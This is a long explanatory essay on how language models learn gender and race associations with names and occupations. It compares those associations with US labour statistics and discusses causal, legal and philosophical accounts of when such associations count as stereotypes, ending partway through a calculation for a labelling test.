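# Occupational stereotypes of gender and race in language models, and whether they carry relevant information

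## What language models learn about names and occupations

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of human writing, and the models learn the patterns in that writing, including social ones.

Some of those regularities involve gender and race. Models learn *name associations*, which link personal names to groups. For example, a model asked to assign a race to the name Lakisha will most likely answer "Black". Models also learn *occupational associations*, which link occupations to groups, so they tend to refer to a nurse as "she" and a carpenter as "he". A link counts as an occupational association whether or not it matches the data on who does the job.

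Researchers tend to judge name associations and occupational associations differently. Americans give the name Lakisha mostly to Black girls. It is also true that most nurses are women, but a person's gender has no bearing on whether they can nurse. An occupational association becomes an *occupational stereotype* when it affects how a model treats a person or task where it should have no influence. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) calls name associations "causally real" and occupational ones "causally irrelevant".

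### How prediction produces associations

Developers build a model in two stages, and the first and larger one is pretraining. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes this stage. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds information from the surrounding tokens to each list, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

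Nobody has to write a rule about nurses for the model to acquire one. Suppose that, wherever the training text has "The nurse said that" followed by "he" or "she", the next word is "she" in a fraction *q* of cases. If the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the rest, its average penalty is

−*q* · log *p* − (1 − *q*) · log(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A model that always guesses half and half does worse than one that has picked up the imbalance. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion in the text, and the same pressure links Lakisha to whatever writers usually say about people called Lakisha.

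How often text pairs an occupation with a gender need not match that gender's share of the occupation, because people mention what is unusual and leave the ordinary unsaid. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting neighbouring words alone would suggest that nursing is a more male occupation than playing quarterback. Methods that learn from all the contexts of a word can avoid this error, because "nurse" appears in many of the same contexts as words about women even when nobody writes "female nurse". They do not always avoid it, so a model's occupational associations can differ from employment figures for reasons unrelated to people's attitudes.

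The second stage is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Chang and Bergen describe two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues to train the model on prediction, but with examples that people have written or selected to show good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer predicts which of several responses people would prefer and uses that prediction as a reward. Both methods aim to change what the model says to users, and a developer can use them to discourage it from guessing a stranger's gender from a job title. An assistant's answer about a nurse therefore reflects both the pretraining text and the developer's preferences, so a measurement on a model that has had only pretraining may not hold for the assistant built from it.

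### Name records and labour-force shares

Researchers check whether associations with names are accurate by comparing them with birth and census records. The US Social Security Administration publishes counts of the names that parents give to girls and to boys, and the Census Bureau released a list of first names by gender from the 1990 census. Researchers can use such a list to calculate what percentage of people called Taylor or Leslie are women. Neither list records race, so researchers need other sources for it, such as US birth certificates, which include the race of the parents.

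The standard reference for occupations is the annual household survey data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Its tables give each occupation's *labour-force share* for a group, which is the percentage of workers in that occupation who belong to the group. These are the 2025 averages for a few familiar jobs.

| Occupation | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic (any race) |
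|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 47.1% | 75.7% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Registered nurses | 87.3% | 70.6% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2% | 82.4% | 10.5% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | 85.9% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 51.9% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 6.1% |
| Carpenters | 3.1% | 88.9% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 43.3% |
| Nursing assistants | 86.9% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 13.4% |

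(The 2025 figures average eleven months, because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. The Bureau also withholds shares for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers.)

In this table, women are usually the majority in occupations where they are over-represented, because men and women each make up about half the workforce. A racial minority can be over-represented in an occupation without being its largest group. Black workers are about three times as common among nursing assistants as in the whole workforce, and Asian workers are more than five times as common among software developers, but White workers are the largest group in both occupations. They are also the largest group in almost every other occupation in the Bureau's tables. Manicurists and pedicurists, 67.5% of whom are Asian, are a rare exception. If a model answers "Black" when asked for the race of a nursing assistant,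 it names the most over-represented group but, on the Bureau's figures, not the most likely one. The accurate answer depends on whether the question is about over-representation or likelihood.

A labour-force share, such as the high percentage of nurses who are women, also doesn't give the chance that a working woman is a nurse. The Bureau's figures imply that about 3.1 million of the 76.9 million employed women, or 4%, are registered nurses.

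### The word-embedding studies

Researchers first found these associations in word embeddings, a simpler technology than today's chatbots. An embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, often 300, which a program computes from the contexts where the word appears. The list defines an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Differences between arrows also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic can solve the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?"

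Bolukbasi and colleagues applied that arithmetic to an embedding trained on Google News articles. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They then drew a line between "he" and "she" and measured where occupation words fell along it. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian were furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher were furthest towards "he". A second embedding, trained with a different method on general web text, put the occupations in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be identical order), so the pattern is probably not specific to Google News.

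They also checked the results against human opinion. Ten US crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and the ratings had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the word's position on the line. The positions followed the ratings in general but must have differed from them for many individual jobs. In a separate test, the team used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he". At least half the raters found 29 of them stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and at least half found 72 appropriate, such as queen and king.

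The team's remedy sorted the vocabulary into two groups. It kept the gender of words that have one by definition, such as "brother" or "businesswoman". It treated other words, including "nurse" and "receptionist", as gender-neutral, without taking into account how many nurses are women. It then removed these words' component along the gender direction, so that "nurse" would be equally far from "he" and "she".

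Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, did ask. Their draft appeared a month later, and the journal *Science* published a revised version in 2017 as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They used an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and gave every occupation word a score:

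score = (average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words) ÷ (standard deviation of all those cosines)

The female words were "woman", "girl", "she" and the like, and the male words were their counterparts. They compared the scores for 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, taken from the Bureau's 2015 tables, and found a correlation of 0.90. They then compared the scores for 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Jesse and Jordan, with the 1990 census list, and found a correlation of 0.84. They suggest that this correlation is slightly weaker because the name data is old. The draft calls both kinds of association "veridical", meaning true to the facts.

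These numbers are striking, but they do not establish how large the associations are. A correlation shows whether the scores rise in step with the employment figures, so it would stay at 0.90 even if the embedding exaggerated or shrank every imbalance in proportion. The embedding also had entries only for single words, so the team had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer". They dropped the fifth of names whose vectors looked least like names, since a word like "Will" has other uses.

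The comparison with official figures also covered only gender. For race, the team tested names from a well-known hiring experiment. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the embedding, the European American names were closer to pleasant words like "joy" and "love" than African American names such as Lakisha and Jamal were. The effect size was between 1.28 and 1.50, depending on the word list, out of a maximum of 2. The test measured associations between names and attitudes, so it does not show whether the embedding links Lakisha to Black women as often as birth records would warrant.

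So one embedding contained fairly accurate pictures of American naming and the American labour market, along with a preference for White people's names, all in the same form. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could identify the prejudice unaided. They use "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for bias with harmful consequences, and knowledge of those consequences has to come from outside the text. Later work has automated the search for associations but still relies on people to interpret them. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that lists an embedding's biases without being given the groups or topics in advance. The program took its names from Social Security records, and crowd workers confirmed that the biases it found in three public embeddings largely matched human stereotypes.

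### Two genders and American racial categories

Nearly all this research uses two genders and a short list of US racial groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only the contrast between female and male, and recruited raters only in the United States. Shan and Mueller use two genders and four racial labels (Black, White, Asian and Hispanic), and acknowledge that these are simplifications. Such a study leaves out people who are neither men nor women, Native Americans, and people of more than one race. The label "Asian" covers both Ming and Avani, although Chinese and Indian names have little in common. An association that fits the US labour market may be wrong for Nigeria or Japan, where names and workforces differ.

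The racial labels also complicate comparisons between a model and official statistics. A test with four labels makes Hispanic an alternative to White, but the Bureau counts Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. The same person can therefore be counted as both, and the four shares for carpenters add up to 139%. This difference can change which group is the largest in an occupation. In the Bureau's figures, nursing assistants are 50.7% White, 39.3% Black and 13.4% Hispanic. If most of the Hispanic workers are also White, counting them only as Hispanic could lower the White share to about 37%, below the Black share.

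Even with agreed categories and good statistics, the two early teams would still disagree about "nurse". Both found that the word was associated with women, but Bolukbasi and colleagues classed this as a stereotype and set out to remove it, while Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted it as accurate information about employment. Neither team was wrong about the data, so more data of the same kind cannot settle the disagreement. Settling it requires an account of when a link between a group and a name or job is knowledge and when it is a stereotype, as well as measurements of how large the stereotypes are in current models.

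## Statistical information, causal relevance and stereotype

Knowing that a person is a nurse allows a good guess at their gender. Shan and Mueller nevertheless call the link between occupation and gender causally irrelevant and want models to stop relying on it. Both claims can be true, because a fact can be informative about someone's gender even if it should not be used in a particular decision. The word "causal" makes it easy to confuse whether a fact is informative with whether a decision should rely on it.

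### Two definitions of causal irrelevance

Shan and Mueller's definition concerns *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can identify and switch off. A feature's *indirect effect* on a task is the change in the model's answer when they do so:

indirect effect = log(probability of the answer with the feature on) − log(probability with it off)

If a model gives the label "female" a probability of 0.8 for "nurse", and this drops to 0.5 when researchers switch off a feature, the indirect effect is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47. Shan and Mueller want the effect to be zero when the feature is causally irrelevant to the task and nonzero when it is relevant.

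The formula measures a feature's influence but not which tasks the feature is relevant to, so Shan and Mueller classify their tasks in advance. They count matching a name to a gender or race as relevant, and matching an occupation to a gender or race as irrelevant. Matching an occupation to a level of education is sometimes relevant, presumably because some jobs require a particular degree and others don't. An experiment can then test whether a feature affects the model's answer about nurses, but Shan and Mueller have already decided whether it should.

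The classification also affects the scoring, because matching the official statistics counts as success for education but as bias for gender and race. On education, Shan and Mueller compare the model's answers with Bureau of Labor Statistics data. On gender and race, they compare the answers with an even split between the labels. They measure the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A model that labelled registered nurses female 87.3% of the time, which is the official figure, would be 0.45 bits away from an even split, and the maximum for two labels is 1 bit.

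Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, apply the idea to judgements of ability. They call an attribute causally irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of a person's expertise once profession and education are fixed. They class gender, race and socioeconomic status as irrelevant, and profession, education and age as relevant, though by age they mean only the difference between a child and an adult. If a user asking how to reverse a linked list mentions being a woman and a developer, the model should take account of "developer" and ignore "woman".

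Shan and Mueller's definition concerns inferences from an occupation to a group, while Fuentes and Mueller's concerns inferences from a group to a person's ability. Someone could consistently accept one and reject the other, for example by thinking that a model may guess that an unknown nurse is a woman but must not rate a male nurse lower for being a man.

The condition that profession is fixed matters a great deal, because men and women are not equally likely to be software developers. By the Bureau's figures, about 2.1% of employed men are, compared with 0.6% of employed women. If a user doesn't mention a profession, an assessor has some statistical reason to think that a man is more likely than a woman to be a developer. Fuentes and Mueller also run prompts that leave the profession out, and they count any difference between men and women in those prompts as bias too, though their definition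 doesn't quite cover that case. One could defend this choice on the grounds that the user's question is much better evidence of expertise than the user's gender. One could also make the ethical argument, which doesn't depend on causes, that an assistant should treat its users alike whatever the statistics.

### What causes what, and what predicts what

People confuse three questions about a cue such as a name or a job: whether it changes the probability that a person belongs to a group, what the causal relationships are, and whether it should affect the answer to the task at hand. Researchers can answer the first using employment and birth records and the second using social science, but neither kind of evidence can settle what a model should do with the cue.

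In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the graph for gender, one arrow runs from gender to first name, because parents usually choose a name to suit a baby's sex. Other arrows run from gender to occupation by way of schooling, social norms about suitable work, and discrimination. No arrow runs back to gender, because neither a person's name nor their occupation determines their gender. The graph for race has much the same shape. Race influences the names that parents choose, and it influences occupation through schooling, family wealth, immigration and discrimination.

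Name and occupation therefore occupy similar positions in the graph. Each is partly an effect of gender, and guessing gender from either one means reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. If name associations are "causally real" and occupational ones are not, the direction of causation can't be the reason. A more plausible reason is that people use names partly to mark gender, whereas hardly anyone takes up nursing to show that they are a woman. This makes names the more reliable cue in most cases, but it doesn't make occupations uninformative. (The graph also needs an arrow from name to occupation, since the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment responded differently to different names.)

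*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) uses "causal" in yet another sense. It measures the effect of a job word on the gender that a model predicts, by putting each job into each of 50 prompt templates and averaging the results. Jobs and templates are chosen separately because a researcher who wants to write about women might otherwise pair "nurse" with sentences that already suggest a woman, and then attribute the model's answer to the job word. Measuring the word's effect on the model doesn't assume that nursing causes anyone's gender, and Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open what the ideal answer would be.

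As for probability, the simplest way to compare cues is to use odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (how common the cue is in the group ÷ how common it is outside the group)

Women are 47.1% of US workers, so the odds that a randomly chosen worker is a woman are 0.89. About 4.0% of employed women are registered nurses, compared with 0.52% of employed men. Learning that the worker is a registered nurse therefore multiplies the odds by 7.7, to 6.9, or a probability of 87.3%. If 99% of the people with a certain name are women, in a population with equal numbers of women and men, learning that a person has that name raises the odds that the person is a woman from 1 to 99.

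Here are the same calculations for some other cues, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2025 and two imaginary names.

| Cue | Group | Share before the cue | Share with the cue | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse | Women | 47.1% | 87.3% | 7.7 |
| Licensed practical or vocational nurse | Women | 47.1% | 89.9% | 10 |
| Preschool or kindergarten teacher | Women | 47.1% | 97.1% | 38 |
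| Carpenter | Men | 52.9% | 96.9% | 28 |
| Nursing assistant | Black | 12.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 |
| Manicurist or pedicurist | Asian | 7.5% | 67.5% | 26 |
| Name borne 99% by women | Women | 50% | 99% | 99 |
| Name borne 80% by women | Women | 50% | 80% | 4 |

The strongest and weakest cues in the table are both names. "Carpenter" and "preschool teacher" are much better evidence of gender than a name that men often have too. If statistical information alone separated knowledge from stereotype, some occupational associations would count as knowledge and some name associations would not.

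A large multiplier doesn't always make a group the likely answer. Learning that a worker is a nursing assistant multiplies the odds that the worker is Black by 4.5, but this raises them only from 0.15 to 0.65, which is still below even odds.

Cues can also be combined. Suppose a registered nurse has a name that is 99% male, and the name has no connection with nursing apart from gender. The odds that this nurse is a woman are 6.9 ÷ 99, or 0.07, a probability of about 6.5%. Knowing the occupation raises the probability from 1%, but the nurse is still much more likely to be a man.

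### One nursing statistic in three tasks

The relevance of the 87.3% figure depends on the question. When a model is asked to guess the gender of a US registered nurse about whom nothing else is known, the figure is the best evidence available. A model that always answers "woman" will be right 87% of the time. One that answers "woman" at random in 87.3% of cases will be right only 78% of the time, and one that splits its answers evenly will be right half the time. Always answering "woman" is therefore the most accurate of these policies, but it gets every one of the roughly 450,000 male registered nurses wrong. If the question allows a qualified answer, "probably a woman" is better than any of these.

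Now suppose that the model reads "The nurse said he was tired", where "he" can only mean the nurse. Even if one writer in a thousand called a female nurse "he" by mistake, the chance that this nurse is a woman would be below 1%. The pronoun makes the labour-force share almost irrelevant to the nurse's gender, and a model that then calls the nurse "she" has misread the sentence.

Sentences that mention two people are trickier. Chen and colleagues give the example of a physician who hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients". The pronoun refers to the physician, whether it is "he" or "she". If a model switches its reading to the secretary when the pronoun changes, an occupational association has overridden the meaning. If the meaning allowed both readings, the association would be legitimate evidence, but weak support for anything important.

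The last task is to rate a nurse's competence. The proportion of nurses who are women doesn't help here, because the rating depends on how good this nurse is. Even judging by group averages would require knowing how female and male nurses compare in skill, which the proportion doesn't show. If a model rates a male nurse lower because most nurses are women, the rating is both unfounded and unfair to him.

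### Removing, keeping or sorting the associations

Many researchers would prefer to remove occupational associations from language models altogether. They argue that employers, schools and banks mostly use models to learn what a particular person can do, and that gender and race have no bearing on this. An association learned from text can affect more than answers to statistical questions, so it may influence a reference letter or a shortlist without anyone noticing. The resulting errors fall on people who are already unusual in their jobs. The share of each gender and race in an occupation also partly reflects past discrimination, so a model that treats those shares as normal may help to preserve them. These researchers consider such harms worse than losing a little of a model's information about the labour market.

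A model with no occupational associations could not report that men are rare in nursing or detect that an advertisement shows only female nurses. It also could not recognise a stereotype, a point that *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) makes about the association between women and shopping. This is the best argument for treating accurate base rates as knowledge. A base rate is how common something is in a population, before one learns anything about the individual, and neglecting it is a standard mistake in reasoning about probability.

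Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, pose the problem with Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. What they call the base rate principle favours the belief that Jonathan is the doctor. The fairness principle would have people treat the two as equally likely to be. The Bureau's figures put women at 41.7% of physicians outside emergency medicine, radiology and surgery. If a man and a woman are a randomly chosen physician and registered nurse, the odds that the man is the physician are

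(0.583 × 0.873) ÷ (0.417 × 0.127) = 9.6

or about 91%. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" is being generous, but not accurate.

Cao and Banaji also found that when participants learned relevant facts about the individuals, their stated beliefs took account of those facts. Their implicit beliefs, which show up in automatic associations, followed the base rates and barely responded to facts that contradicted the stereotype. Once it is clear that Elizabeth is the doctor, the base rate should no longer affect the judgment. The case for keeping accurate statistics in a model therefore depends on the model being able to disregard them when it has such information.

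Wang and colleagues argue that the task should determine whether a model uses statistical differences between groups. They distinguish three kinds of fairness test. *Descriptive* tests concern the world as it is, such as which racial group is over-represented in an occupation. *Normative* tests concern what should happen according to some stated value, such as whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. *Correlation* tests leave open which of these the answer should reflect. For example, the prompt "The woman worked as" doesn't specify whether the model should describe a typical woman or avoid typecasting her.

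They reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks, and 32 of them treated any difference between groups as unfair. A model that ignored gender and race could get full marks on such a test. More than half of the 37 were correlation tests, and none tested whether a model could correctly identify which groups are under-represented in which occupations. The team therefore wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the right answer treats groups differently, and in the other half it treats them the same. One score is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly, and a second score drops when the model also treats groups differently when it shouldn't. A model that always treats groups differently, or never does, can't do well on both scores.

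Some of their examples involve jobs where group membership matters. US law lets a synagogue limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. Google's Gemini suggested casting Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China, which is hard to defend as fairness. A model therefore has to account for exceptions to the rule that gender and race are irrelevant to employment.

The main difficulty with this view is that people rarely specify the task so precisely. Someone who asks for a short story about a nurse hasn't said whether the nurse should be typical. Shan and Mueller's instruction to pick a gender for each occupation is ambiguous in the same way, so their zero-influence rule adds a value that the prompt doesn't state. Wang and colleagues declined to write correlation tests for this reason, but users will go on making such requests and models have to answer somehow. The normative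 questions are also open to dispute, but this still seems the most defensible of the three positions. It lets a model report that 87% of registered nurses are women while forbidding it to use the figure against a man who applies for a nursing job. On this view, whether a cue is "causally irrelevant" depends on the task, so the same association can be knowledge in one conversation and a stereotype in another.

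### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied a harder case, in which groups do differ on average in something that an employer cares about. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of *statistical discrimination* in the early 1970s to explain how an employer with no dislike of any group might still treat groups differently. In Phelps's model, the employer has an imperfect measure of an applicant's ability, such as a test score, and combines it with the average for the applicant's group:

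estimate = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the reliability of the test, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.5, and their groups average 60 and 50. The employer estimates their abilities at 65 and 60. If the averages are correct, this employer will make smaller errors overall than one who ignores them. The group average affects the estimate less as the test improves, and not at all when the test is perfect.

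Under Fuentes and Mueller's definition, a rational assessor disregards gender and race. But an assessor who only wanted accuracy would use any difference between groups that remained after accounting for profession and education. Their definition therefore assumes either that there is no such difference or that a moral rule forbids using it.

Occupational associations don't supply the average that Phelps's formula needs. Labour-force shares describe who does a job, but the employer needs to know how well they do it. A group with a low share could even be better at the job. If men face obstacles to entering nursing, for example, those who persist might be better than the average nurse. An employer who treats a low share as a sign of low ability is making a statistical mistake rather than practising statistical discrimination in the economists' sense.

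Expectations can also create the differences that seem to justify them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that this can happen even when two groups start out equally able. If employers expect little of one group, its members gain less by training, so fewer of them train, and discrimination has then made the employers' low estimate of the group's average accurate. A language model used by thousands of employers could have this effect on a larger scale than any single prejudiced manager.

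US law often forbids treating individuals according to group averages, even when the averages are accurate. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, even though women live longer on average. According to *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, constitutional law usually bars the government from using sex as a proxy for other traits. The Virginia Military Institute may not treat being male as a sign of the "will and capacity" to succeed there, but it may set different training requirements for women and men, because the law makes an exception for "real differences". The boundary between forbidden proxies and real differences is surprisingly unclear, according to the article.

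If a real difference in ability between groups remained after accounting for everything on an applicant's CV, an employer who ignored it would still lose some accuracy. The law generally requires employers to accept that loss, and Fuentes and Mueller accept it too when they call their assessor rational.

### Whether an accurate generalisation can wrong someone

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with judging a person by an accurate statistic. Much of the debate concerns an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where the historian John Hope Franklin was giving a dinner on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman called him over, handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of very few Black members, and nearly all the club's many attendants were Black.

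Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, accepts that the woman made a mistake, but argues that she didn't neglect the base rate, since her assumption fitted the proportions in the club very well. Gendler sees a dilemma for anyone who lives in a society structured by race and rejects that structure. They can either fail to learn some facts about how groups differ, and so know less about their own society, or learn those facts and then use mental effort to control the associations that follow.

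Others think the dilemma can be escaped. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies that people don't activate everything they have learned, and can arrange their surroundings so that the biased associations stay inactive. Madva, in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, asks whether people should try to erase their knowledge of stereotypes, if merely having it biases their behaviour. That would be a strange aim for anyone who wanted to fight discrimination, since they would have to forget the stereotypes they were fighting. A developer faces the same choice between trying to remove an association from a model and trying to stop it from having an effect where it shouldn't.

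In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger (2020) argues that the woman at the club reasoned badly as well as behaving rudely. Bolinger distinguishes between giving a claim a high probability and *accepting* it, which means no longer considering that it might be false and acting as though the matter were settled. On Bolinger's view, the woman could reasonably have thought that a Black man in the lobby was probably an attendant, but she was not entitled to rule out the possibility that he wasn't, because she would insult him if she was wrong.

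Bolinger offers a test for whether the evidence is good enough to treat a claim as settled. We rank the available actions by their expected value on the present evidence, then rank them again as if the claim were certain. If the best action changes, the evidence isn't good enough, unless it is of a kind that directly licenses ignoring the alternative.

A letter to an unknown registered nurse makes a simple example. Suppose, with invented values, that a correct "Dear Ms" is worth 1 point, a neutral "Dear Nurse" is worth 0.5, and addressing a man as "Ms" costs 5 points. If the nurse were certainly a woman, "Dear Ms" would be best. With a probability of 87.3%, its expected value is

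0.873 × 1 − 0.127 × 5 = 0.24

and the neutral greeting wins. The writer shouldn't accept that the nurse is a woman. If the mistake cost only 1 point, "Dear Ms" would be worth 0.75 and the guess would be fine. The statistics are identical in both versions, and only the harm from a mistake has changed.

High probability alone doesn't settle such cases, as Bolinger argues with two legal examples. If an unidentified bus causes an accident, the fact that one company owns 90% of the buses in town doesn't seem enough to hold it liable. But if two companies ran equal numbers of buses, a witness known to be 80% reliable who identified the bus as one company's would be enough, even though the probability is lower. Bolinger also argues that racial generalisations expose the same people to the same mistake repeatedly, which makes each mistake worse. Franklin's inconvenience at the club was small, but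 a Black professional may face the same assumption throughout a career.

A critic could reply that the woman's belief was fine and only her behaviour was at fault. She could have thought "probably an attendant" and politely asked. Bolinger's view is compatible with most of this reply, because it allows the judgment that someone is probably an attendant. Bolinger and the critic disagree about whether treating a probable claim as settled is a mistake even before anyone acts on it.

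A language model can easily turn a probability into an assumption. It may give "she" a probability of 0.87 after "the nurse", but it has to choose a word. Once it has written "she", it uses that word to predict what follows, so the rest of the story will usually be about a woman, even though the model has no further evidence of the nurse's gender. This does little harm in a story, although if the model always picked the likelier word, a thousand such stories would have a smaller share of male nurses than real hospitals do. In a letter about a real nurse, it does the harm that Bolinger describes.

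### Changing gender or race alone

Both definitions of causal irrelevance involve changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. This is also a familiar test for discrimination. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop causal graphs, says the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been equal. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) quotes Pearl and reports the objection that this test reduces race to something like skin colour.

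Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop that objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Within departments the gap disappeared, and sometimes women did slightly better. Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to admission, which would represent discrimination, and another path through choice of department. To isolate the direct arrow, one imagines everybody applying to the same department and changes only their sex.

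This works only if each arrow represents a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the others, an assumption called *modularity*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and race meet this assumption. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a society, including which subjects people expect women to study and which jobs they expect them to do. Without any of these, discrimination based on the bodily trait alone would lack what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong and would be closer to discrimination by shoe size.

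The objection matters for Fuentes and Mueller's definition, which fixes profession and education before comparing people. Gender and race have already shaped both. Ten years as a surgeon may reflect more determination in someone whose colleagues tried to discourage them, so identical CVs aren't necessarily evidence of identical ability. Holding a factor fixed also doesn't make its influence fair. Phenomenal World (2020) published an essay arguing that causal methods treat direct effects of race as discrimination and indirect ones as legitimate, and so present a moral judgement as a technical result. If schools steer girls away from physics, gender's effect on occupation through schooling is unfair even if no employer discriminates.

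Defenders of the causal approach reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour, among others, has argued that race and sex are causes in this sense. This answers the objection that experimenters can't change a person's race, but it doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that the idea of changing only a person's race is coherent.

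Researchers who experiment on language models can answer this objection better, at least initially, because they don't have to change anyone's gender or race. They can change one word in a prompt, keep every other word the same, and compare the model's answers. Nobody disputes that the word caused the difference, but it is less clear what the word stands for. A model that rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily with the same CV has responded to the name, but the name may suggest a social class or a neighbourhood as well as a race, and it may alter how the model interprets the rest of the CV. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that such connotations are part of what race means. A researcher who wants to separate race from class will need more than one pair of names.

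## Asking models to label names and occupations

In a *labelling test*, researchers give a model a name or an occupation and a short list of groups, and the model has to pick one. The answers are easy to count, so this is the simplest way to measure a model's associations. Shan and Mueller used almost the same prompt for names and for occupations, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The models usually labelled names correctly and gave many occupations the same gender label every time. It is harder to tell how strong an association those unanimous labels reveal, because small changes to the test can change the score a lot.

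### The names, the occupations and the prompt

Shan and Mueller used 400 first names, with 50 for women and 50 for men in each of four racial groups. They took the Black, White and Hispanic names from an existing dataset. Most of the Asian names have a probability above 0.7 of belonging to an Asian person, according to another dataset. The 41 occupations come from WinoBias, an older test of how models interpret pronouns. They include nurse, sheriff, CEO and janitor, and a few awkward ones like "mechanician" and "sewer" (someone who sews).

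Each prompt contains eight names or eight occupations and an instruction to pick a label for each, such as Male or Female. The model writes the label after the item in one version ("nurse - Female") and before it in the other ("Female - nurse"). Each name appears in four prompts per task and each occupation in eight, listed with different items each time. There are 523 prompts: 200 each for the gender and the race of names, and 41 each for the gender, race and education level of occupations.

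The models used *greedy decoding*, always choosing the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always produces the same answer, so an occupation's label can change only if its neighbours or its position in the list changes.

Shan and Mueller tested four post-trained models: two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 and two of Meta's Llama models. The "9B" in a model's name means it has 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training.

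### Accuracy on names

When the label came after the name, Gemma-2-9B got the race right for 94.9% of names and the gender right for 87.3%. Random guessing would get 25% right on race and 50% on gender. Llama-3.3-70B got the race right for 92.5% to 98.8% of names, depending on the racial group, and Llama-3.1-8B for 88.5% to 97.8%. Both Llama models did worst on Black names, and both got the gender right for 87% to 89% of names. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, got 61.8% right on race and 80.8% on gender.

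Race was easier to label than gender, even though it had four possible labels instead of two. Many of Gemma-2-9B's gender mistakes were on names like Anindya, Barkha, Chiharu and Jiao, whose gender is rarely clear in English text, and the model tended to guess that they were female. Its mistakes on race also included some Asian names, such as Blong, Wing and Avani. The choice of names also raises the race scores. The test keeps mainly distinctive Asian names, so it doesn't show how well a model would do with Asian Americans called Kevin or Grace.

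### Measuring one-sided labels

Occupations have no correct gender, so Shan and Mueller couldn't score those labels for accuracy. They counted how often each occupation got each label, and used KL divergence to measure how far the counts were from a reference distribution:

KL = sum over all labels of *P* × log₂(*P* ÷ *R*)

Here *P* is the fraction of the time that the model chose a label, and *R* is that label's fraction in the reference. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. For gender, the reference is an even split, so *R* is 0.5 for both labels. If a model labels "nurse" Female seven times out of eight, the calculation is

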